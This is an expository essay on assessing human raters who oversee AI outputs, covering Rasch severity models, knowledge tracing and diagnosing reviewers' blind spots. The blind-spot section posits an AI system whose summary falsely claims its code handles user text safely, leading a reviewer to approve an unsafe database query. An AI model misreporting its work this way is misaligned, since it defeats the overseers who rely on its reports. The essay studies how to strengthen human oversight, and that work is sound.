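A harsh rater can look skilled in these models. If every known-answer item contains a planted flaw, a rater who rejects everything gets them all right, and both the Rasch model and knowledge tracing will produce a high estimate of competence, so the employer has to include sound changes too. Suppose Ana then rejects 60% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones, while Ben rejects 90% and 60%. Ben catches more flaws, but Ana is better at telling flawed from sound, because her two rejection rates are 2.6 logits apart and his are 1.8 apart. The rest of the difference between Ana and Ben is severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others whatever the quality of the output.

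Severity also matters when raters give scores and nobody knows the right one. Examiners of written and spoken language have the same difficulty. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), writes that the luck of the draw can affect a candidate's mark, since lenient raters award more than severe ones. The method he introduces, which Michael Linacre set out in 1989, gives a separate number to each thing that influences a score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. The model gives the log-odds that an output receives score k instead of the score just below it:

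log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. High marks for coherence may be easier to earn than high marks for accuracy.
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to score k. It can differ between raters.

Take an output of quality 1, a criterion of difficulty 0 and a scale of poor, fair and good. Three invented raters would score it with these probabilities:

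| Rater | Severity | Thresholds | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | −1 and 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Severe | 1 | −1 and 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Central | 0 | −3 and 3 | 2% | 87% | 12% |

The severe rater is less than half as likely as the neutral one to call the output good. The central rater avoids both ends of the scale without being harsh. This habit is called centrality, and it shows up as widely spaced thresholds. An employer that looked only at averages couldn't tell a central rater from one who had been given a run of middling outputs.

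Thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments for hate speech. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the estimated thresholds were out of order, a sign that the answer options were not working as successive steps. A severe rater in that study was one reluctant to call a comment hateful, so an employer should check which direction counts as severe on its own scale before acting on a severity estimate.

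### Why raters must score the same outputs

Quality and severity enter the formula only as a difference, θ − ρ, so it predicts the same score when a rater of severity 1 rates an output of quality 2 as when a rater of severity 0 rates an output of quality 1. Suppose Ana and Ben rate only the outputs of one AI system, two colleagues rate only those of another, and the first system gets higher scores. That system may be better, or Ana and Ben may be more lenient. Collecting more ratings in the same way can't show which explanation is right, because adding the same amount to the quality of all the first system's outputs and to Ana's and Ben's severity leaves every predicted score unchanged.

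The manual for Facets, Linacre's software for fitting these models, calls such data disconnected. According to its page *Subset connectedness*, the program then reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Only measures within the same connected group can be compared. Raters can also be connected indirectly. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same outputs, and Ben and a third rater both rate some others, the model can usually put all three on one scale.

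Shared outputs cost more because the employer pays for more than one rating of each. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) examines how to spend a limited budget on double scoring. If most pieces of work can have only one rating, it advises giving every rater the same small linking set, though the estimates are still less precise than if two raters scored everything. If groups of raters received work at random, the Facets manual offers the cheaper option of assuming that the work's average quality was the same in each group. It also recommends starting the analysis while raters are still working, when it is easy to move a few of them between groups.

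Even if every rater scores every item, we can estimate only how severe raters are relative to one another. If they are all too lenient towards unsafe database queries, their shared leniency inflates the estimated quality θ. This is the systematic error *b*, which neither averaging nor correcting for relative severity removes.

### Two corrections of real ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of summarisation, an early use of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the data contain 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, people, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Many summaries had only one rater, but there was overlap because most raters who took an article scored all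 19 summaries of it, and some summaries had two or more raters.

Agreement was modest, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. The values are low partly because raters gave a 7 so often. Most of the summaries may have been very good, or the raters may have been unable to tell good from very good.

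Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 stood out most because they also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, which had no training on human feedback, was the best AI model on raw averages. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of those two models, so the correction raised its estimated quality.

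That is a large change from one statistical adjustment, and there are reasons for caution. Nobody had established which summaries were really better, so the study couldn't test whether the new ranking was more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the work as a proof of concept, fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a single model that included the systems as a facet. Each fit has its own zero point, so a ranking across systems depends on how those zero points are aligned.

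Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used a better design for comparing scores over time. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on a nine-part rubric, with parts such as delays, frozen video and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of most batches after that.

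On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The agent improved by an estimated 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period of about five months. Raw scores showed almost no trend, because B joined and lowered the average while the agent was improving. From early May to 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, while the adjusted average rose by 0.48. A manager reading the raw chart could have concluded that months of engineering had achieved very little.

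A worked throughout, so we can check the correction against A's scores alone. They improved by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the adjusted estimate of 0.102. B's arrival therefore can't be the source of the trend, but A could have gradually become more lenient. The applicants also changed, with the share of interviews for software jobs rising from 17% to 27% between March and May.

B's severity also varied across the rubric. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on delays but only 0.13 below on the structure of the conversation. The two mostly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. If the firm had added one constant to all of B's scores, it would have overcorrected some parts of the rubric and undercorrected others, and might have sent its engineers to fix the wrong fault. Ana's employer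 would likewise need separate severity estimates for security, logic and test reports.

### Severity that changes

The gap between A and B also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, more than chance would explain. The standard model assumes that a rater's severity stays the same and all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a rater can be harsher on one subject than on another, and severity can depend on the subject the rater scored just before. Ana might judge an ordinary code change more harshly if she had just read an excellent one.

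The model also has a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the terms on the right of the formula. The higher it is, the more closely a rater's scores follow quality, and when it is near zero the scores barely depend on quality. Discrimination can change over a session as raters warm up or tire.

In the main test, a hundred members of the public each sniffed ten odours at home and rated them on qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 on the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, so people got better at telling the odours apart. The evidence that one odour affected the score of the next was weaker, because the plausible range included zero even for the raters with the largest estimated effects. On a measure of predictive fit where lower is better, letting difficulty and severity vary from odour to odour improved the value from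 11,159 to 9,660, and adding the effects of order improved it only to 9,646.

This flexibility carries a risk for oversight. If the model can treat Ana as unusually severe towards one code change, it can attribute her low score to bias, even if she gave that score because only she had noticed a security hole.

AI judges can change more abruptly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI models score practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam. Moving to a newer version of a model could shift its scores by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. An employer that uses AI judges alongside people should therefore treat each version as a new rater.

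### A severe expert and a lenient bystander

Imagine two more raters. Vera notices every flaw and has high standards. On a scale from 1 to 7, she gives sound code changes a 5 and flawed ones a 2. Leo notices no flaws and gives every change a 6. Half the changes they rate are flawed, so Vera's average is 3.5 and Leo's is 6. An employer that judged raters by their averages might tell Vera to be more generous.

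Correcting for severity helps a little. Moving both averages to 4.75 raises Vera's scores to 6.25 and 3.25 and lowers all of Leo's to 4.75. A flawed change that Leo rated no longer beats a sound one that Vera rated. But the flawed changes Leo rated still score the same as the sound ones he rated, and well above the flawed ones Vera rated. A change's score still depends on who rated it, because Leo's scores contain no information about quality and no adjustment can add any.

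Severity also varies separately from accuracy in real raters, though less starkly. The scores from Sunkavalli's AI judges all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points. Aligning each judge with a set of human-marked essays reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10% in the worst case, though the judges still disagreed about individual essays.

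Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined what remains after such a correction. They fitted many-facet models to the scores that eight people and 17 AI judges gave to 1,600 summaries, then looked for judgements where the scores were still far from the model's prediction. By this measure, 75% of the judgements about consistency were hard for the AI judges, compared with 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for the people. An employer could use these gaps between actual and predicted scores to decide which kinds of case to test its raters on. The gaps are weak evidence of missing knowledge, though, because ambiguous cases produce them too.

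Leo's constant 6 would show up in his thresholds. If he scored at random between 5 and 7, he would be harder to spot, and the discrimination parameter would be the better guide. But without known answers, the model can estimate discrimination only from how well a rater's scores fit with everyone else's. If Vera had ten colleagues who all overlooked unsafe database queries, the model would estimate that those changes were good, because ten of the eleven raters scored them highly. Vera's low scores would then look inconsistent, and an employer that dismissed its least consistent rater would lose the only one who could see the problem.

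If the correct answers were known, a confusion matrix could record how often each rater gives each verdict for each correct answer. This would show that Vera's verdicts are accurate and Leo's are not, but it wouldn't show whether Leo lacks competence, makes no effort or has different values.

Zhang and Esposito's reviewer B was much stricter than reviewer A on the graded parts of the rubric, but B flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for A. B may have missed serious failures while marking the agent down for long pauses, or A may have been too quick to call a failure critical. Zhang and Esposito cannot say which reviewer is right. Their correction makes the two sets of scores comparable over time, but it doesn't show what either reviewer understood about the interviews.

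## How accurately learner models estimate what students know

Knowledge tracing and item response models estimate what a student knows, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to test the models against things they can observe. Most studies check whether a model predicts a student's next answer. Fewer check whether it predicts the student's score on a later test, and very few check whether using it improves anyone's decisions. Almost all the participants were school or university students. Ana's employer would care most about the two rarer kinds of study, because it has to trust her with work that nobody marks.

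### Predicting the next answer

The usual score for these predictions is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gave Ana probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 of judging four code changes correctly, and she judged only the first and third correctly. The model ranked three of the four possible pairs of right and wrong verdicts correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

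AUC depends only on the ranking of the probabilities. Dividing all four by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model's estimates for her would be much too low. An employer that uses a threshold needs to know whether 95% of raters with an estimate of 0.95 have the skill, and a high AUC doesn't show that.

A model can also have an AUC above 0.5 with no information about the individual student. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, ran Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) on simulated students who all attempted the same 50 exercises in the same order, and treated every exercise as a separate skill. The model could then learn only students' average performance on each exercise, but its AUC was 0.62.

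### The shrinking lead of deep knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the explicit account of learning with a neural network, a program with many numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. The network processes a student's answers in order. After each answer, it updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, then outputs a probability of success for every exercise the student might try next. It has no parameters for guessing, slipping or mastery. Because it uses the whole history, it can use success on one skill to predict success on another, whereas BKT handles each skill separately. For 50 skills, BKT needs 200 parameters, while the original network had about 250,000.

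Piech's group reported an AUC of 0.86 for deep knowledge tracing on data from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor, compared with 0.67 for BKT. Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 when they ran basic BKT on the same data, and they suspected that the original comparison had calculated the two scores in different ways. Adding forgetting to BKT raised its score to 0.83. Together, the rerun and the addition of forgetting removed about four-fifths of the original gap. They then added individual ability and automatic grouping of exercises into skills. This version did about as well as deep knowledge tracing across four datasets, scoring higher on two and lower on two.

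The forgetting parameter helped a surprising amount, since students probably forget little between one exercise and the next. Khajah and colleagues point out that it makes the model more sensitive to recent answers, and that a student who was distracted on the last exercise is likely to do badly on the next one too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tracking attention instead of knowledge. Such a model might lower its estimate of Ana's skill at the end of a tiring day, when she needs a break and not more training.

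They also found a correlation of 0.39 between students' accuracy on earlier skills and their accuracy on the next one. If raters are similar, Ana's employer could use her results on logic errors to make a weak first guess about how well she recognises security holes.

The best model depends largely on the amount of data. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) compared models on nine datasets. Logistic models such as performance factors analysis were most accurate on small datasets and deep knowledge tracing on large ones, according to a summary in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025).

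Cook, Zerouali and colleagues, in *UNVaMP*, found a similar pattern with newer models. One of their datasets came from 478 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work website, who studied statistics by filling in missing words. Another came from 107,169 pupils using a school maths curriculum. The AUCs on these two datasets were:

| Model | 478 crowd workers | 107,169 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.72 | 0.65 |
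| Logistic model with automatically selected features | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SAINT, a large attention-based network | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| UNVaMP, their own network | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The large network was the worst of the four models on the small dataset and matched the best on the big one. An employer of raters will usually have hundreds of people rather than a hundred thousand, so it should probably start with a logistic model. However, the crowd-worker data favoured that model somewhat, because the experimenters had deliberately varied the spacing of practice and the model had features hand-designed to capture it.

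AUCs from different studies are hard to compare, even when the datasets have the same name. In *RegKT*, Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025) got 0.74 for deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments data from the same school year as Piech's, after keeping only the 500 most attempted exercises. They raised this to 0.77 by penalising the network when its estimate of a student's ability differed from an item response model's. If a vendor quotes an AUC of 0.86 for its rater model, a customer can therefore learn very little from it unless the vendor also reports a simpler model's AUC on the same data.

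### Noise, drift and uncertainty

Newer networks have improved little on some benchmarks. In *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 14 of 15 deep models scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on one ASSISTments dataset, and only two beat the original deep knowledge tracing model. The models may still be missing something, or the remaining variation in students' answers may be unpredictable, as when a student guesses.

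Raters with the same average accuracy can have very different patterns of right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues simulated two kinds of student who were each right about half the time. One kind answered at random. The other repeated the previous result 95% of the time, which produced long runs of right and wrong answers. A simple pattern-finding program correctly predicted 50% of the first kind's results and 94% of the second's. If Ana is right about half of her known-answer items, she may be guessing, or she may have good weeks and bad ones.

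They used the same program to sort real answers by how uncertain they looked. In data from a 2020 machine learning competition, three-quarters of the answers fell into the most uncertain band. Adding a neural network raised accuracy in that band by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in the most certain band. In an algebra dataset, the gain in the most uncertain band was 2.8 points. So the most uncertain answers contained some signal that the simple program missed. The method doesn't give an upper limit on accuracy, and nobody knows how close the best models are to that limit.

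Accuracy also falls as a fitted model gets older. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, fitted several models to data from one school year and tested them on later years, using records from 2019–20 to 2023–24. Every model got worse. AUC fell by about 0.03 for BKT, about 0.05 for performance factors analysis, and about 0.17 for an attention-based network that treated each exercise separately. That network had 12.4 million parameters, compared with about 2,000 for BKT.

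Lee and colleagues removed rarely used problem sets so that the exercises would stay similar from year to year. Ana's employer could not do this, because each new version of an AI system may make different mistakes. Its learner models would probably go out of date faster than the school models did. The stability of BKT may therefore matter more to the employer than a few hundredths of AUC.

An employer also needs to know how much evidence lies behind an estimate. If a model gives Ana a 50% chance of spotting the next flaw, it may have no data about her, or she may have found half of 200 flaws. Standard deep knowledge tracing outputs the same number in both cases. In *Uncertainty-preserving deep knowledge tracing with state-space models*, Christie, Cook and Rafferty built a network that represents a student's knowledge as a probability distribution, which narrows as answers come in. They tested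 it on about 49 million answers from 157,338 US pupils. Its AUC was higher than BKT's and slightly lower than the best deep models'.

For one simulated student, the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about 40 answers. Answers became less informative about current knowledge as they aged, so a long record can't replace recent tests. The UNVaMP network also outputs uncertainty estimates, but Cook and colleagues say these have no formal guarantees, so a stated 90% range may not contain the true value 90% of the time.

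Language models can read the questions, which most learner models treat only as identification numbers, but the four tested in *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) were poor at predicting whether students would answer maths questions correctly. Always predicting a right answer would have been correct 51.3% of the time, and the best of these freely downloadable models beat this by only about five percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, but an employer should still check for this optimism before using a language model to estimate what its raters can do, because the errors that such a model fails to predict are the ones that matter most in oversight.

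### Tests taken after the tutoring ends

A model that predicts answers inside a tutor may only have learned how students behave in that tutor, so Corbett and Anderson also compared BKT's estimates with scores on separate tests. After some modifications, the model predicted those scores fairly well. But Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, 2019) note that it tended to overestimate the scores, especially for students who had needed a lot of extra practice. They add that, as far as they knew, none of the dozens of papers on deep knowledge tracing had made such a comparison.

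Mastery learning makes it harder for a learner model's estimates to predict differences in test scores. In one course that Scruggs and colleagues describe, the tutor kept students practising until their estimates passed 0.975. The students all finished with nearly the same estimate, but their test scores differed. If Ana's employer trains every rater until the estimate passes 0.95, it can't use the final estimates to decide who is best.

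Scruggs and colleagues compared several models using 598 sixth-grade students who were learning about decimals. Each student worked through 36 or 48 problems covering four skills, then took a test with 43 items. For each skill, the researchers used both the model's final estimate and the average of its predictions over all the student's practice. The correlations with test scores were:

| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Placing on a number line | Completing a sequence | Adding decimals |
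|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Performance factors analysis, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Performance factors analysis, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Deep knowledge tracing, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

An estimate that correlates with test scores at 0.71 accounts for about half the variation in them, and one that correlates at 0.44 accounts for about a fifth. Some of the variation comes from the test itself, since only four items covered completing a sequence, while 22 covered ordering decimals.

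The choice between final and average estimates mattered more than the choice between performance factors analysis and deep knowledge tracing. Scruggs and colleagues suggest that this is because, for three of the four skills, nearly all the final estimates were close to 0 or 1, although few students got every test item right or every one wrong. The average also reflects how much trouble a student had while learning. Extreme final estimates can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also helped with ordering decimals, where no final estimate was above 0.95 or below 0.05. Still, the benefit of averaging suggests that an employer should keep each rater's full training record. Two raters may both finish above the threshold, one after a single mistake and the other after twenty, and the second is probably riskier to leave unsupervised.

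Other comparisons have favoured different models. Khalid and colleagues report that in a later study by Scruggs's group, a very simple baseline predicted scores on a test after a learning game better than most learner models. They also cite work in another setting where BKT outperformed deep knowledge tracing. A model's rank at predicting the next answer is therefore a poor guide to how well it estimates lasting knowledge.

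Most of these tests were also fairly easy for the models to predict. The decimals test covered the same four skills as the lessons, and students took it on the same software. The final tests in the UNVaMP study were harder to predict, because crowd workers took them two minutes, one day or three days after practising. Without information about elapsed time, the model overestimated performance on the delayed tests, and the error grew with the delay. When Cook and colleagues added elapsed time to the model, the error after a day or more almost disappeared. Ana may go months without seeing an unsafe database query, so a model of her knowledge should at least include the date she last saw one.

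### Better decisions and better learning

Learner models that predict answers about equally well can differ in how well they guide teaching. Khalid and colleagues simulated students who had to master two skills by working through tasks, and used a learner model to choose each task and decide when to stop. BKT and deep knowledge tracing predicted answers with accuracies of 70% and 72%. But students taught using BKT typically reached mastery after six tasks, while those taught using deep knowledge tracing needed 14. The deep model stopped the lesson too early in 24% of runs. In most runs its estimates never indicated mastery, so the researchers had to end the lesson after 30 tasks.

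They then had 12 university teachers make the decisions. The teachers taught space travel to imaginary camels, so that they wouldn't rely on what they already knew about a subject. The screen showed past results and predicted chances of success. For BKT and performance factors analysis, which are interpretable in that they estimate ability explicitly, it also showed a graph of that estimate. Teachers trusted these two models more and found them easier to use.

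Their decisions were no better, though. Students typically reached mastery after eight tasks with BKT, and after seven with either of the other models. Teachers stopped before mastery in 16% of the lessons with BKT, compared with 3% of those with deep knowledge tracing. BKT's graphs tended to overestimate what students knew, and the teachers may have believed them. The study used 12 teachers and simulated students, so it is weak evidence about classrooms. It still gives Ana's manager a reason to be careful with a skill meter, because an inflated estimate, convincingly displayed, could lead the manager to stop checking her work too soon.

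The evidence that tutoring software helps real students learn is much stronger. Corbett and colleagues report that students using early cognitive tutors finished their exercises in as little as a third of the usual time and scored up to a letter grade higher on tests. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later ran a large randomised trial of the group's algebra course, published in 2014. The researchers matched schools in seven US states into similar pairs, then randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt the course for two years while the other kept its existing one. They found no effect on algebra scores in the first year. In the second year, high schools using the course scored higher, by enough to move a typical student up about eight percentile points. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

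These gains don't show that the software estimated knowledge accurately, because the schools adopted a whole course in which students also got hints and immediate feedback. Corbett and colleagues list integrated courses and support for teachers among the reasons the tutors had spread to about 150 schools by 1999–2000.

The part of the software that uses the estimates could raise scores even when the estimates are wrong. For example, a model that underestimates every student might assign three times as many problems as they need, and the extra practice might raise their scores. To test the estimates, researchers would have to give two groups the same software and the same total amount of practice, but use the model to allocate practice in only one group. A better result in that group would show that the estimates helped to direct practice, but not that they were accurate enough to decide whose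 approval to trust. A mistaken approval can do far more harm than a few minutes of needless practice, for example by letting a security hole into software that people use.

### From training to the job

The people in these studies were there to learn, and nobody relied on their work. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) probably offers the closest comparison to an overseer who does well in training and is then trusted on the job. The study followed 86 undergraduates who were paid to teach maths online to middle-school pupils. The tutors paused this work to take six short lessons, each on one technique, such as giving effective praise or reacting to a pupil's error. In each lesson they read about a situation, chose a response from a list, wrote one of their own and explained their reasons.

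When the tutors went back to work, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read transcripts of their sessions and judged whether each technique had been called for and, if so, whether the tutor had used it well. The study used simple training scores instead of a learner model, so it tests whether performance in training carries over to work. Any learner model for overseers would also depend on this carryover.

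Tutors' scores in training only weakly predicted their scores in real sessions. Across 405 pairs of lessons and sessions, a tutor who scored one standard deviation higher in training scored on average 0.25 standard deviations higher in real sessions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a tutor at the 84th percentile in training would on average be at about the 60th percentile in real sessions. For individual techniques, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.28, and only two of the six were statistically significant. Part of the overall correlation may reflect differences between techniques, since a technique that is easy in a lesson is probably also easy in a session.

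The correlation of −0.02 was for reacting to errors, the technique most similar to Ana's work. Tutors had improved most on this technique in training, with scores rising by 25%.

The relationship may look weak partly because of the measurements. On three of the six techniques, tutors already scored above 90% before the lesson, which left little room for differences between them. The scoring of real sessions was also unreliable. When two researchers coded ten transcripts, the language model's agreement with them ranged from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Thomas and colleagues attribute the low values to the small sample, in which some codes hardly varied. Random scoring errors pull correlations towards zero, so the true relationship could be stronger. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.6 between simulated and real performance in medical training.

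They also suggest a reason that would apply to oversight. Each lesson gave tutors a situation that called for the technique, but in a real session they had to notice such situations for themselves. If Ana takes an exam knowing that every code change contains a flaw, her score will measure how well she can find flaws when she is looking for them, but not how often she would suspect one in a long change with a reassuring summary. Known-answer items hidden among her ordinary work would test both.

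Tutors' written responses predicted their behaviour at work better than their multiple-choice answers did, and combining the two was only marginally better than using the written responses alone. An approve-or-reject verdict is a multiple-choice answer with two options, so having Ana explain some of her verdicts may be worth the extra time.

The quality of the tutors' responses in real sessions rose slightly after the lessons, from 65.5% to 68.1%. But it had already been rising gradually, and Thomas and colleagues found no evidence that the lessons caused the improvement. The tutors had received no feedback on their real sessions.

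### Which conditions of tutoring hold in AI evaluation

Learner models have worked best in conditions that the designers of tutoring software largely control. Employers of overseers can recreate some of them.

| Condition | In tutoring | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The program has the answer to every exercise. | This holds for planted flaws and for outputs that someone can run or check. It fails for most preference labels and for work that no expert can judge. |
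| Many short items | Students in the *Foundational ASSIST* data each gave 344 answers on average. | Raters may make this many judgements, but their employer can mark only a few. A code review or an audit can also take much longer than a maths exercise. |
| Known curriculum | The designers list the skills, and the list changes slowly. | This partly holds for well-catalogued flaws such as security holes. It fails when a new AI system makes new kinds of mistake. |
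| Immediate feedback | Students learn at once whether they were right. | This rarely holds. An employer can give feedback on known-answer items, but doing so reveals which items were tests. |

The shortage of marked items may be the most limiting in practice. Suppose Ana judges 40 code changes a day and one in 20 has a known answer. She would produce two marked verdicts a day, or about 40 in a month of 20 working days. If her employer wanted to test 40 security rules, it would get one verdict per rule each month. It would need at least six months to collect the six correct verdicts per rule that BKT needs, and by then the developer may well have replaced the AI system whose code she was checking.

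## Blind spots: missing knowledge, misconceptions and false beliefs about what the AI did

Two marked verdicts a day are too few to measure forty skills, but after some months they may show that Ana keeps approving one kind of flaw. If she has approved most of the planted changes with unsafe database queries, she has a blind spot, which is a class of flaws that an overseer regularly misses without knowing it. Knowledge tracing would lower the estimate of her skill at spotting unsafe queries, but it wouldn't explain why she misses them, which her employer needs to know to choose a remedy.

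Ana may lack the skill. If she never learned that text typed by a user can carry commands, an unsafe query looks normal to her. Or she may have a misconception, a stable false rule that produces predictable wrong answers. For example, she may think a query is safe once the code removes quotation marks from the user's text. This stops some attacks but fails where the query expects a number, because the attacker needs no quotation marks there. Or she may understand queries but hold a false belief about this code. She read in the AI system's summary that the database receives the user's text separately from the command, which is the standard safe method, and she believed it without opening the file.

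A security course would help if she lacks the skill. If she has the wrong rule, the course might not correct it, because much of what she heard there about cleaning user text would seem to confirm it. If she trusts the summary, she already knows what the course teaches, and her employer would do better to hide the summary until she has read the code.

### Four versions of one code change

To find out which explanation is right, the employer can write several versions of one code change, chosen so that the explanations predict different verdicts. In the versions below, an accurate summary describes how the code builds the query without saying whether it is safe.

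| Version of the change | Right verdict | Ana lacks the skill | Ana has the wrong rule | Ana believes the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe query, quotation marks left in, accurate summary | Reject | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Unsafe query, quotation marks removed, accurate summary | Reject | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Safe query, quotation marks left in, accurate summary | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve |
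| Unsafe query, quotation marks left in, summary falsely describes the safe method | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |

With the wrong rule, Ana approves an unsafe change and rejects a safe one. An employer that planted only flawed changes would never see this false alarm. She also gets two of the four verdicts right, so a model that uses only right and wrong answers could easily misclassify her as guessing.

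People slip, so the employer needs more than one verdict on each version. If Ana departs from her usual pattern one time in ten, one verdict on each of the four versions will match that pattern only 66% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on three examples of each version raises this to 89%, but requires twelve items for one kind of flaw. The employer should use most of any further items on the false summary, because only that version separates a competent reviewer from one who believes the summary.

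The employer could also ask Ana what the code does with the user's text before she gives her verdict. If she described it wrongly, that would suggest a false belief about the code, while a correct description followed by a wrong verdict would suggest missing knowledge or a wrong rule. But the question might prompt her to read the file she would otherwise have skipped, which would prevent the error the employer was trying to detect.

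### Bugs in subtraction

Arithmetic teachers have the same trouble telling one cause of error from another. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. The researchers thought so too until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. This sum came from a word problem that he had set up correctly, but he did the addition on scratch paper. The teacher saw only the wrong total and assumed he had trouble with word problems too.

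Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. They described each faulty procedure, or bug, as a small change to the correct one. Their program BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY used a library of bugs to diagnose pupils from their answers. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain that they accept that a pupil has a bug only if it generates the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones, a standard that random errors would rarely meet.

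To subtract 128 from 207, a pupil has to borrow, because 8 is larger than 7, but the next digit is 0. The correct procedure changes the 0 to 9 and the 2 to 1, which gives 17 − 8 = 9, 9 − 2 = 7 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer is 79. A pupil with the bug Borrow-From-Zero changes the 0 to 9 but leaves the 2 alone, so his last step is 2 − 1 = 1 and he writes 179. VanLehn infers that such a pupil has probably had lessons on borrowing across zero, since he does half of it, and either missed the other half or forgot it.

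Another bug, Smaller-From-Larger, never borrows. It subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. The two bugs give these answers:

| Problem | Correct answer | Borrow-From-Zero | Smaller-From-Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 354 − 126 | 228 | 228 | 232 |
| 207 − 128 | 79 | 179 | 121 |

A test made up only of problems like 58 − 23 would detect neither bug, however long it was. The last problem identifies both because a pupil can write any number, and each bug leads to a different one. Ana can only approve or reject, so several wrong rules can lead her to the same verdict. One verdict can divide the three explanations into only two groups, so telling them all apart takes at least two versions of a change. A single well-chosen subtraction problem may be enough to identify a pupil's bug.

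Some pupils' bugs changed between two tests only a few days apart. Brown and VanLehn call this bug migration, and they noticed that only certain bugs turned into each other. In their theory, a pupil who is missing part of the procedure reaches a step he can't carry out and improvises a repair so that he can continue. If he never learned to borrow, he may skip the column, give up on the problem, swap the two digits or write zero. Each repair produces a different bug from the same missing piece. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, an online summary, quotes VanLehn's later view that the underlying procedure is stable and the pupil's choice of repair varies.

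A reviewer may also improvise when she reaches code she can't follow. Ana might rely on the summary one day, look for removed quotation marks the next, and reject the change to be safe the day after. Her verdicts would look erratic, though one gap in her knowledge would explain them all. For this reason, Brown and VanLehn advise against spreading a diagnosis over several sessions. At two marked verdicts a day, Ana's twelve items would take six working days even if all of them tested database queries, so her employer should probably give her all twelve in one sitting. The test would then be less realistic than one with items hidden in her ordinary work.

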